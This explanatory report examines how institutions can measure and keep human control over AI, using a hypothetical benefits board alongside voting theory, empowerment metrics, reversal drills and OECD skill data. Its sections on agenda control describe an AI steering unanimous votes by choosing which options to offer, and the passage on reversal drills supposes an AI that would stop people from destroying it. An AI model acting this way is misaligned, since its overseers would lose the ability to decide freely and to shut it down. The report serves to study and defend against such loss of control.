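Suppose the board meets in April to discuss whether people should decide all claims involving irregular income, and members write their own reasons beforehand. In May it discusses a similar proposal about claimants with two jobs, but an AI assistant drafts everyone's reasons. Each of the seven members gives one speech at each meeting. Coders score each speech on four of the index's categories, for a maximum of 9 points. The day after each meeting, an examiner questions every member without notes or AI. All the results are invented.

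| Measure | April: own reasons | May: assistant's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Appeal to the common good (0–1) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Respect for groups (0–2) | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Respect for counterarguments (0–3) | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| **Average score per speech (0–9)** | **4.9** | **8.7** |
| Members who can explain their own reason | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Members who can state the best opposing reason | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
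| Members who changed their mind and can say why | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Members whose point a colleague can repeat | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Effective number of arguments | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The interviews suggest that members mostly stopped deliberating, even though the quality of their deliberation nearly doubled when judged by the transcripts alone. In May, members read out good reasons that they could not explain and replied politely to objections that they had not taken in.

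The most useful speech in April got one of the lower scores. A member who once lived on benefits said that her employer had paid her October wages in February, and that she had borrowed money for food in the meantime. A speaker who supports her conclusion only with an illustration gets a 1 for justification on the index. But the speech changed two colleagues' minds, because they had assumed that a large payment meant a claimant was doing well. In May the assistant turned her notes into two complete arguments about administrative accuracy, which scored a 3 but left out what she knew from experience.

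The board would be even more likely to miss this if it also used AI to score the transcripts. If the same model writes and scores the speeches, it may favor its own habits, and good scores would then not be independent evidence that anyone had deliberated.

An assistant might also help members be heard if they find writing difficult or are working in a second language, and the interviews would show that too. Comparing two meetings about different subjects cannot establish that the assistant caused the difference. If the board meets 24 times a year, it could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether members may use the assistant. At the end of the year, it could compare the interviews and speeches from meetings where the assistant was allowed with those from meetings where it was not.

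## Measuring who holds the power to decide

A board could deliberate well and still control very little if an AI system held some of its votes or chose which options it considered. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, a US research institution. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to work out which participants could get the outcome they want by acting together.

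A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a collective decision whatever the others want. If four of the benefits board's seven votes settle a question, any four members form a decisive coalition, and so do any five. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would leave the rest unable to settle the decision. A coalition of four is minimal, but a coalition of five is not, because any four of its members can still settle the question.

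Moon and Boudreaux track three things over time: how decisive coalitions are distributed among the participants, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people. They also describe three routes by which people can lose power:

- *Human disenfranchisement.* Fewer people take part. If the board shrinks from seven people to three, the number of minimal coalitions falls from 35 to 3, and two people can settle everything.
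- *AI enfranchisement.* AI systems gain a share of the decision, for instance through seats on the board.
- *AI agenda control.* AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

### Three AI seats on the board

Suppose the office gives three of the seven seats to AI systems from the same supplier, which always vote together. This bloc needs only one more vote for a majority, so it forms a minimal coalition with each of the four people. The fifth minimal coalition is all four people together. One person who sides with the AI systems can therefore outvote the other three, and people can overrule the systems only if all four agree.

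The table compares this board with some others. Each decides by majority.

| Board | Minimal decisive coalitions | Those that include AI | Fewest people who can settle a decision, with any AI allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| Three people | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Four people, three AI seats that vote separately | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Four people, three AI seats that vote together | 5 | 4 | 1 |
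| Three people, four AI seats that vote together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The share of minimal coalitions that include AI can be a misleading measure of its power. That share falls from 97 percent when the three AI seats vote separately to 80 percent when they vote as a bloc, although the AI is more powerful as a bloc. A better measure is how often a participant could change the result by switching sides, assuming every combination of the other votes is equally likely. When all seven participants vote separately, each could change the result 31 percent of the time. When the AI seats vote as a bloc, the bloc could do so 88 percent of the time and each person about 13 percent of the time.

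The board's decisions may get better or worse as a result. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) includes a proof of Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority is more accurate than a single voter if voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If seven people are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 71 percent of the time. If the AI bloc is also right 60 percent of the time, the mixed board is right only 64 percent of the time, because three copies of one judgement add little. But if the bloc is right 90 percent of the time, the board is right 89 percent of the time. The board's accuracy therefore doesn't measure people's control, since its decisions could get much better while people lost most of their power over them.

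In the last row of the table, three people can still attend, speak and vote on every item, but they have no power because they can never affect a result. Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, and suggest monitoring how far a group is from it. Taken literally, this definition also covers a board of seven people who can act only unanimously, since their one minimal coalition is the whole board. Monitoring therefore has to track who is in the minimal coalitions as well as how many there are.

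Attendance also affects who holds the power to decide. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) suggests identifying concentrated power by finding the smallest coalition that can force the outcome of any vote its members take part in. At a full meeting, the bloc of three AI seats still needs one person's support. But if the rules require only a majority of those present, and two of the four people are ill, the bloc can win any vote by three to two.

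For high-stakes decisions, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. A minimum of one person would change nothing on the mixed board, because every decisive coalition there already includes one. With a minimum of three, the AI bloc would need three human votes instead of one. All four people would still have to agree to act against the bloc, so the office might also let any three of them revoke the AI's seats.

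Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI, an AI system developed for the fund, had become a voting member of its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members of the board, which the country's prime minister chairs. If a decision needs five votes, there are 56 possible groups of five members, and each member, including SKAI, belongs to 35 of them. One vote in eight gives SKAI modest power. But according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, the board also used AI in 2025 to analyse data and prepare recommendations. This may influence the board's decisions more than SKAI's vote does.

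### When an AI chooses the options

Suppose all seven members of the benefits board are people again. Staff have written ten proposals for handling irregular income, and an AI system chooses two of them for the board to vote on. The board still has 35 minimal coalitions, all of them human. But even if all seven members agree, they cannot adopt any of the other eight proposals.

Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people don't know about the options the AI has excluded. Counting votes would miss it, so the model has to treat it as a separate route. One way to count it is to treat the choice of options as part of the decision. For a proposal to pass, the AI then has to select it and four people have to vote for it. Each of the 35 minimal coalitions therefore has five members, including the AI.

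This gives the AI a veto, and it may have more power than that. Suppose it can predict how each member ranks the ten proposals, and members always vote for the one they prefer. The AI can then get a proposal adopted by pairing it with one that a majority likes less. This fails only for a proposal that would lose to all nine others, and there can be at most one of those, because if there were two, one would have to beat the other. The AI can therefore bring about any one of at least nine of the ten outcomes, even though every vote is free and honest.

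For example, the AI might offer the board a choice between keeping the current system with a clearer refusal letter and suspending all payments while people check every file. All seven members would probably vote for the letter. The minutes would record a unanimous human decision, and nobody would learn that five members would have preferred an option the AI hadn't offered, which was to let people decide claims from applicants with irregular income.

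People controlled agendas long before AI. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* recounts a case in which the Roman Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a consul who had been found dead. The Senate usually voted first on guilt and then on punishment, which would have led to banishment. Pliny, who was in the chair and wanted an acquittal, asked for a single vote among the three options. Acquittal would win that vote with the support of about a third of the senators, although a strong majority preferred banishment to acquittal. Pliny could change the result by replacing two votes with one, while leaving all three options available.

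An AI system that writes the board's briefings can also influence which issues members consider. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) models a hiring committee in which Alan and Betty each care about two issues, one of which they share. Alan's issues lead to hiring a candidate, John, while Betty's lead to no clear decision. The result depends on whether the committee considers only the shared issue or every issue either member raises. A briefing that left out late wages could similarly change the benefits board's decision, even if it included all ten proposals.

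The office can detect agenda control only if it keeps the options that the AI rejects. Several times a year, a clerk could ask board members to rank all ten proposals before they see the two the AI selected. If the AI is serving the board, its pair should nearly always include the board's favourite, which a random pair would include 20 percent of the time. The audit works only if people wrote some of the ten proposals, because it cannot reveal an option that nobody thought of.

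The board also has no say in how the supplier trains the system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to decisions throughout AI development, and a count of the board's own votes leaves those decisions out.

### Rubber-stamping

People can hold every vote, see every option and still approve whatever the AI recommends. RAND therefore suggests also tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how much the AI has authority to decide. The board's figures might develop like this (all invented):

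| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions made up only of people | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| AI recommendations that the board rejects | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Time per decision | 20 minutes | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Kinds of decision that the AI makes without the board | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The formal distribution of power has not changed in five years, but the other three rows suggest that the board is deciding less and less. Each of these rows also has an innocent explanation. The AI may have improved, its briefings may have become clearer, and the nine kinds of decision may be trivial.

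Figures on how much authority AI has are especially easy to misread. Samruk-Kazyna's *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board* sets out a plan to involve AI in 70 percent of the fund's management decisions within two years. "Involve" could mean that the AI summarises the documents for a decision or that it effectively makes the decision. An office should record which decisions the AI settles, whether anyone can undo them and how many people they affect.

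A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Imagine two offices where reviewers overturn 18 of 4,000 AI decisions a week, and every reversal is correct. In the first, the AI makes 20 mistakes a week and reviewers catch 90 percent of them. In the second, it makes 200 and they catch 9 percent. Both offices have an override rate of 0.45 percent, but uncorrected mistakes affect two people a week in the first and 182 in the second.

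Tests with planted errors can separate the two cases, because the override rate depends on three quantities:

*override rate = error rate × hit rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate*

Suppose such tests show that reviewers catch 70 percent of errors and wrongly overturn 1 percent of correct decisions. If they overturn 178 of the week's 4,000 decisions, or 4.45 percent, the AI's error rate is (4.45 − 1) / (70 − 1), or 5 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because reviewers probably catch fewer errors in their ordinary work than in tests.

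The board's decisions can't be checked against correct answers, so its members need another method. Boudreaux tells RAND that he sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Board members could likewise write down how they would vote before they see the AI's recommendation.

Suppose two boards each reject 2 of 100 recommendations from an AI. On the first board, a majority initially disagreed with the AI 3 times, so the board accepted one recommendation that most members had opposed. On the second, a majority initially disagreed 30 times, so the board accepted 28 such recommendations. Good arguments may have persuaded the second board all 28 times, and interviews after the meeting would help show whether they did. The first board's agreement with the AI is reassuring only if its members didn't get their initial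 views from that AI.

### Power as the range of goals people can reach

Votes and overrides concern who decides, while Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure what people can bring about. They designed the measure as an objective for AI systems, which would act to preserve and increase human power, but it can also be used to assess institutions.

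The calculation begins with one person and one goal, which can be any state of the world she might want. Her capability for that goal, *C*, is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced for delay. If each month of delay multiplies *C* by 0.9, her capability for a goal she is certain to reach in two months is 0.81.

The next step combines all her possible goals into her individual power, *I*:

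*I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)*

If she can reach any one of four goals with certainty, the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits. If she has only a 50 percent chance of reaching whichever she chooses, the sum is 1 and her power is 0 bits. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain options (1 bit) count for more than four with a 50 percent chance each. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form from axioms. The exponent only has to be greater than 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice.

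The last step adds up power across people:

*P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)*

Here *I₁* is the first person's power, *I₂* is the second's, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) sets how much inequality reduces their combined power. With *ξ* at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, it is about −0.1, although they have 4 bits between them in both cases. With *ξ* at 2, if one person loses her last bit, no gain to three others who had one bit each can offset the loss. On this measure, an office could not justify leaving a claimant with no options by giving three managers more power. Heitzig and Potham then combine *P* over time and across uncertain futures in a similar way, so a gain today can count for less than a loss later.

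The measure draws on Sen's capability approach. It concerns what people could do if they chose, regardless of how satisfied they are. It covers goals they might have as well as their current ones, because people's goals change and are hard to infer. A board that likes its AI system would still lose power if it could no longer get rid of the system.

The measure treats all goals as equally important. By this measure, a person has more power if she can choose among 16 typefaces for her refusal letter (4 bits) than if she can choose whether to appeal (1 bit). Sen, by contrast, cared about the freedoms that people have reason to value, which requires judging the goals themselves. Heitzig and Potham avoid that judgement because they want a measure that an AI system can calculate from the structure of a situation, without a list of fundamental capabilities.

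This can hide the loss that matters most for control. Suppose the benefits board has ten goals and an 80 percent chance of reaching whichever it chooses, which gives it 2.68 bits of power as a group. It then adopts an AI system that raises the chance to 95 percent for eight of the goals but lowers it to 5 percent for the other two, which are deciding claims without AI and leaving the supplier. The board's power rises to 2.85 bits, although it now has little chance of taking decisions back from the AI. The long-term version of the measure would count that loss against the system only if someone had predicted that the board would later lose power because of it. An office should report those two goals separately.

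The measure responds to agenda control. A board that could reliably adopt any of ten proposals has 3.32 bits, and one that can choose only between two has 1 bit, even though its votes are the same. Adding options can also reduce power, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the best number of options is about *e^β* − 1, where *β* is how accurately a person chooses. With *β* at 2, a person picks the option she wants 88 percent of the time from a choice of two, and 45 percent from a choice of ten. Her power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 1.02 with ten. An AI that shortened the board's list to six might therefore increase the board's power, provided that it did not choose the six to suit itself.

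A related objection is that controls nobody understands give no power. If the supplier gives the board a panel of 16 switches, each producing a different policy, members who know what each switch does have 4 bits of power. But if the switches have no labels, members have a 1 in 16 chance of getting the policy they want. Each policy then adds only 1/256 to the sum, so the panel gives them almost no power.

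Heitzig and Potham's formula can reflect this because it uses a model of how people actually behave. Some older measures of empowerment count what a perfectly informed person could do, so the panel would get the maximum score. However, the formula's result depends on the model being accurate. An AI that wrongly assumed the board had read the manual would calculate 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that an AI doing research for people might make findings that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people did.

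So far they have worked out the measure for simplified situations and left estimating it in realistic ones to a companion paper. A benefits office could not confidently calculate its power in bits, but it could list the outcomes its board might want and ask how likely the board would be to achieve each one within, say, three months.

### Taking a decision back

That list of outcomes should include ending the AI's role. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have now from the probability that they will keep or regain it.

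Boudreaux, writing for RAND, gives three reasons why a loss of control might become irreversible. AI systems in control would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation.

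A reversal drill would test this directly. The benefits office could take back all claims with irregular income for two weeks:

1. *Decide.* The board meets without an AI briefing and votes on which decisions to take back.
2. *Stop the system.* The office's own staff remove the AI's authority over these claims without the supplier's help. They record how long it takes and whether any other software still acts on the AI's results.
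3. *Do the work.* Reviewers decide the claims from blank forms. The AI keeps running in the background, but nobody sees its answers until the drill is over. Experts check every refusal before the letter goes out, so that claimants don't pay for the test.
4. *Choose again.* The board votes on whether to return the claims to the AI. Its authority does not come back automatically.

Suppose 400 of the 4,000 weekly claims involve irregular income, a claim takes an hour to decide by hand, and 12 of the 40 reviewers are qualified to do it (invented figures). In a 37-hour week, those 12 can decide 444 claims, which is enough to cover the 400. But the other 28 reviewers must then check the remaining 3,600 claims, with about 17 minutes for each instead of 22.

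If the board took back all 4,000 claims, more than 3,500 people would join the queue every week. The board has the same legal power over both groups, but it has the capability to take back only about a tenth of the claims. After a fortnight, with 7,000 people waiting for money, its members would probably vote to give the decisions back to the AI, whatever they thought of it.

Failing a drill is stronger evidence than passing one. Everyone knows the AI will return in two weeks, so staff may agree to work overtime and the supplier has no reason to object. A drill also provides little evidence about whether an AI system would accept permanent removal. Heitzig and Potham find that an AI designed to preserve human power would usually let people pause it, unless they paused it too often or depended on it too much. But in most cases it would prevent them from destroying it, because they would then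 lose its help for good.

An office that wants to know whether it can stop using an AI system has to give one up completely at some point. It could start with a minor one, such as the program that sorts incoming letters. It would end the contract, delete its copy, and have people or a different supplier do the work for a year.

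## Combining the measures and tracking them over time

The benefits office would now have detection scores from its tests, interviews from its board meetings, a count of who can settle a vote, and the results of a reversal drill. It would still have to work out what these measures mean together and whether they are getting worse. Researchers who measure human development have faced this problem for decades, because they want to know what people can do but can usually observe only what people did.

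### Inferring what people could have done

Two countries can have the same birth rate even if people in one have as many children as they want and people in the other cannot get contraception. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), which proposes a Human Capability Metric for global health and development, compares the number of children people want with the number they have. The office could similarly ask reviewers to record their doubts as well as their overrides. Otherwise, a reviewer who had no doubts last week would have the same record as one who doubted ten refusals and let them all stand.

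The proposed metric covers health, productive work, having children, and agency, which is the freedom to pursue one's own goals and to challenge decisions that affect one. It divides a shortfall in agency into three parts:

- *Endowment gap.* A person lacks skills such as literacy or critical reasoning. In the benefits office, a reviewer cannot read a payslip.
- *Structural gap.* Laws or institutions stand in her way. Her screen does not show her the payslips.
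- *Realised gap.* Her skills and circumstances seem adequate, but she still does not act. She could overturn the refusal, but nobody in her team ever does.

The realised gap is the hardest to measure, because someone who never objects may simply have nothing to object to.

One way for the office to find out is to ask a reviewer whether she could overturn a refusal if she wanted to, and why she let the last doubtful one stand. Similar questions appear in a short set on agency that Solava Ibrahim and Sabina Alkire proposed in 2007 for household surveys around the world. Their questions cover who normally makes a decision, whether the respondent could make it herself if she wanted to, and whether she acts from pressure, from fear of disapproval or because she believes in what she is doing. They also cover whether people like her could change things in their community.

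The words "if she wanted to" make this a question about capability, but the answer still depends on what she has come to expect. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, found surprisingly little connection between adults' skills and their sense of influence in *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* Among adults with low literacy or numeracy, 16 percent strongly felt that people like them have a say in government, compared with 18 percent of those with medium skills. In Israel and Poland, adults with low skills were more likely to feel this.

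The same problem affects surveys about AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to how they used Claude. Sixty-eight percent said they learned more with AI, and those who most often handed over whole tasks said so at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill.

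The office can partly correct for lowered expectations by also asking reviewers to rate a fictional colleague. If a reviewer rates someone who overturns nothing and never opens the payslips as "fully in control", her own rating of "fully in control" means little. Comparing survey answers with test results is also useful. If reviewers' confidence stays at 8 out of 10 while their detection rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, they are unlikely to ask for help.

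### Counting the people who fall short

Alkire and the economist James Foster developed a method for combining several kinds of shortfall, which the United Nations uses in its global Multidimensional Poverty Index. (*Beyond Outcomes* lists that index among those that use a geometric mean, but this is a mistake.) Applied to reviewers, it works like this:

1. Set a minimum for each ability, and record whether each person reaches it.
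2. Choose how many shortfalls a person must have before she counts as lacking capability overall.
3. Calculate *H*, the share of people who count.
4. Calculate *A*, the average share of abilities in which those people fall short.
5. Multiply *H* by *A* to get the index.

Suppose the office tests ten reviewers on four abilities and counts anyone who falls short in at least two (all figures invented). Four reviewers meet that threshold, with 2, 2, 3 and 3 shortfalls. So *H* is 4/10, or 0.4, and *A* is 10 shortfalls out of a possible 16, or 0.625. The index is 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25.

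A year later, the same four people have 3, 3, 4 and 4 shortfalls. *H* is still 0.4, but *A* has risen to 14/16, or 0.875, which raises the index to 0.35. A manager who reported only *H*, the share of reviewers who lacked capability, would have reported no change.

The index can also be broken down by ability:

| Ability | People of the four who fall short, first year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
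| Spotting a wrongful refusal | 2 | 4 |
| Working out the right decision | 4 | 4 |
| Recognising a file that should not go ahead | 0 | 2 |
| Deciding a claim from a blank form | 4 | 4 |
| **All shortfalls** | **10** | **14** |

The increase comes entirely from spotting wrongful refusals and recognising files that should not go ahead, the abilities that every reviewer needs.

One weakness of the method for this purpose is that it doesn't count people with only one shortfall. If two of the other six reviewers fall short only in spotting wrongful refusals, the index leaves them out, although their claimants are badly protected. Requiring several shortfalls may make sense when measuring poverty, since a single one might reflect a person's choice or a mistake in the data. But when one shortfall is enough to make control fail, the office should count everyone who has one. In the first year, *H*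 would then be 0.6, and the index would be 12 shortfalls out of 40, or 0.3.

The basic index also treats a reviewer who just misses the minimum the same as one who is far below it, though Alkire and Foster have a version that measures how far below the minimum someone falls. The index also requires all the abilities to belong to the same individuals. An office can use it for its reviewers but can't include the board's ability to reach a decision, because no single reviewer or board member has that ability.

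### Why preconditions should not be averaged

The office might instead score each capability from 0 to 1 and average the scores. Suppose it gives 0.9 each to judging evidence, deliberating and deciding together, and 0.1 to taking decisions back, because people could decide only a tenth of the claims without AI. It leaves out how well people know what they value because it has no score for that.

The table compares this office with two others.

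| Office | Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits office | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| An even office | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The benefits office a year later | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

The benefits office cannot take decisions back from the AI, and its excellent deliberation cannot make up for that, because deliberation does not process claims. Averaging the scores hides this weakness, since the office gets the same mean as one that scores 0.7 on every measure.

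*Beyond Outcomes* suggests the geometric mean as an optional way to combine the metric's four parts. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. It penalises uneven scores but still lets strength in one capability offset weakness in another. In the last row, the office's ability to take decisions back has fallen by a fifth, yet the geometric mean has risen.

The Human Capability Metric has a similar problem within its agency score, which is a weighted sum:

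*loss = λE + μS + ν(1 − S)R*

*E*, *S* and *R* are the endowment, structural and realised gaps, and *λ*, *μ* and *ν* are weights that researchers have yet to estimate from surveys. The metric treats complete exclusion separately, as a total loss. But if the weights were equal, a highly skilled person with a structural gap of 0.9 would count as having lost only 30 percent of her agency. That figure poorly describes the position of the Australian assessors, who were skilled but had almost no power over a tool's results.

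Averaging makes sense when one thing can replace another. If the office distributes files at random, it can use its reviewers' average detection rate to predict how many wrongful refusals they will catch. It should average across people, but not across capabilities that are all required for control at the same time.

Reporting only the lowest score would keep high scores from offsetting low ones, but the lowest score is not always the one that matters. If the office has promised to decide only the 400 most urgent claims during an outage, a score of 0.1 may be enough for taking decisions back, while 0.8 may be too low for spotting errors. The lowest of several uncertain scores is also likely to be too low. If four capabilities each have a true score of 0.8 and the tests have a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the four results will average about 0.75.

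The office should therefore report each figure separately and set a minimum for each. *Beyond Outcomes* similarly recommends publishing separate, unweighted profiles until researchers have estimated the weights for its metric, which is mainly meant to diagnose where people fall short.

There is still a good case for a single index. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an aggregate measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI, so that policymakers can understand it and track it over time. Sen at first resisted reducing human development to one number, but his friend Mahbub ul Haq, who created the Human Development Index, persuaded him that only a measure as simple as national income could compete with it for attention. Separate figures also make selective reporting easy, because an office with seven of them can usually find one that went up and emphasise it.

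Counting the figures that fall below their floors can meet much of this need. The result, such as "one of seven figures is below its floor", gives a busy board member a single number to remember, and strong results on the other figures cannot offset it.

### Trackers that follow AI instead of people

Few existing trackers follow capabilities of this kind. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics and news about AI's influence on the economy, culture and society to monitor gradual disempowerment. AI's growing influence is a reason to worry about human influence, but human influence need not shrink by the same amount.

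The most detailed data on delegation come from AI companies, but they are hard to interpret because a shift may reflect changes in products or classification rather than in how much control people keep. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent. By November, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the broader category of automated use had fallen by 4 percentage points to 45 percent, while collaborative use had risen to 52 percent. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its products, including by letting Claude create files. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts collaborative use at 53 percent in February 2026. It adds that measured automation fell sharply among business customers who connect to Claude through their own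 software because Anthropic changed how it classified their work.

Millions of people probably did not lose abilities in the summer and recover them by November. The product also affects how much people delegate. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical session in Claude Code, a tool that works more independently, takes a single instruction.

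Adoption figures are an even weaker measure of control. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that in 49 percent of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been done with Claude. An office that lets AI make 95 percent of its decisions but could go back to making them itself within a month has more control than one that lets AI make 40 percent and has no staff who could check them.

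*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) suggests how surveys could start to do this, by asking firms which tasks they delegate, whether anyone audits the results, whether people can contest or override a decision, and how the firm records errors. It also proposes counting indicators such as oversight roles, training and documented override procedures. Most of these measures still cover resources and rights rather than capabilities.

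Workload is a slightly more direct measure of control. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. These tools may work well, but employees' control then depends on them. Junior technical positions have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring. This share is worth tracking wherever junior staff are expected to become the next experienced overseers.

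Delegation figures therefore belong on a tracking sheet as background. They indicate where people get less practice, and so where to test first.

### Adults and students as a baseline

The benefits office also depends on the reading and reasoning of people it does not employ, such as claimants who contest refusals and citizens who hold its board to account. The OECD's tests provide a baseline for these skills across whole populations.

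The OECD's latest survey of adults covers about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries. On average, 31 percent of them had low skills in literacy or numeracy, which typically means they struggle to find one piece of information in a short text or fill out a basic form. *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (OECD, 2024) reports that literacy had improved significantly over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots were starting to spread, so the survey is a useful record of what people could do before they had used AI for long, but poor evidence of how AI affected them.

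The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds, is more recent. The OECD (2026) reports that between 2015 and 2025, average scores in its member countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics. Students typically gain about 20 points in a school year. The share of students who performed poorly in reading, mathematics and science alike rose from 16 percent in 2022 to 20 percent in 2025.

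The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports particularly steep recent falls in skills used to judge evidence, such as evaluating information and connecting several sources. "Hasty reading", in which students read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 percent. Only 46 percent of students said they both check whether sources are credible and trust scientific evidence over common sense.

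Chatbots are not clearly to blame for the recent fall in reading scores. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading fell by 14 points from 2022 to 2025, half of the decade's decline, and that 46 percent of students now use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. But reading scores peaked around 2012, long before students had chatbots, and the OECD also points to longer screen time and less reading for pleasure. Chatbots can also do science homework, yet science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025.

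Comparing students with each other does not show whether using AI lowers their scores either. Those who used AI to summarise texts, write drafts or do research scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not. AI may have held them back, or weaker students may ask for more help. Students who used AI weekly for general purposes did about as well as those who did not use it.

### Finding the cause of a fall

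The OECD's survey of adults is a good example of how to look for causes. The share of adults with low skills rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries with two rounds of data. But populations had also become older and included more immigrants, so the OECD recalculated the second round as if the mix of ages, sexes and migration backgrounds had stayed the same. In Austria, this adjustment cut the increase from about ten percentage points to six. In Norway and Sweden, where the share had seemed unchanged, the adjusted figures fell by about five points. The adjustment made little difference in Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic, so the OECD concludes that skills there really weakened.

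The office needs a similar adjustment for staff turnover. Suppose reviewers who once decided claims by hand catch 90 percent of wrongful refusals and newer ones catch 70 percent. With 30 experienced reviewers and ten newer ones, the average is 85 percent. If five experienced reviewers leave each year and newer ones replace them, 15 experienced reviewers remain after three years and the average falls to 77.5 percent, even though no individual reviewer has become worse.

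This adjustment can also hide the effect the office is looking for, since newer reviewers may be weaker because AI took over the work they would have learned from. To find out, the office would have to compare them with people who were equally new before the AI arrived. If it never tested those people, it has lost the best comparison, so an office should test its staff before it installs a system. An office that already has a system can still start testing now, as long as it doesn't treat the first result as normal.

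Random assignment gives a clearer answer. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the reviewers use the automated checker for six months, and then everyone takes a test without it. Detection falls from 90 to 85 percent in the group that had the checker, and from 90 to 89 percent in the other group, perhaps because payslips have become harder to read. The checker would then account for about four points of the first group's five-point drop. With only 200 wrongful refusals in each group's test, chance could easily produce such a difference, so the office would have to repeat the comparison several times. It would also have to accept that reviewers without the checker may miss more errors during each trial.

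A missed error harms claimants whatever caused it, so an office should use the unadjusted figure to decide whether something is wrong, and adjustments and comparison groups to work out what to do about it.

### How often to test, and when to raise an alarm

The OECD surveys adults every ten years. PISA ran every three years until 2025 and now runs every four, K-12 Dive reports. These intervals are short enough to track slow changes in whole populations, but the office could lose most of its experienced reviewers between two rounds.

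How often the office should test depends on how far it is above the floor, how quickly people could lose the ability, and how long retraining takes:

*T ≤ m/r − L*

Here *T* is the number of months until the next test, *m* is the margin above the floor, *r* is the fastest plausible loss per month, and *L* is the number of months before retraining has an effect. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of 200 wrongful refusals a week, and the board tolerates 30 misses a week, which makes the floor 85 percent. If detection could fall by half a percentage point a month and retraining takes four months, the office should test again within 5/0.5 − 4 = 6 months.

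Between tests, the office can record events. The *Democracy Tracker*, which covers 173 countries, is a useful example. Its analysts write monthly reports on events that affect democracy, link to the original sources, and rate each event's impact on a five-point scale from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive (International IDEA, *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide*, 2026). The office could record that the supplier had updated its model, that two experienced reviewers had resigned, or that the board had let the AI decide another kind of claim. A serious event would be a reason to test early.

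Suppose that six months later, reviewers catch 87 percent of 400 wrongful refusals in the test. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 90 percent, so the office can no longer be confident that it is above the floor. By the formula, *T* is now 2/0.5 − 4 = 0, so the office has no time to wait for a clearer result, even though the three-point drop is not statistically significant and could easily be chance.

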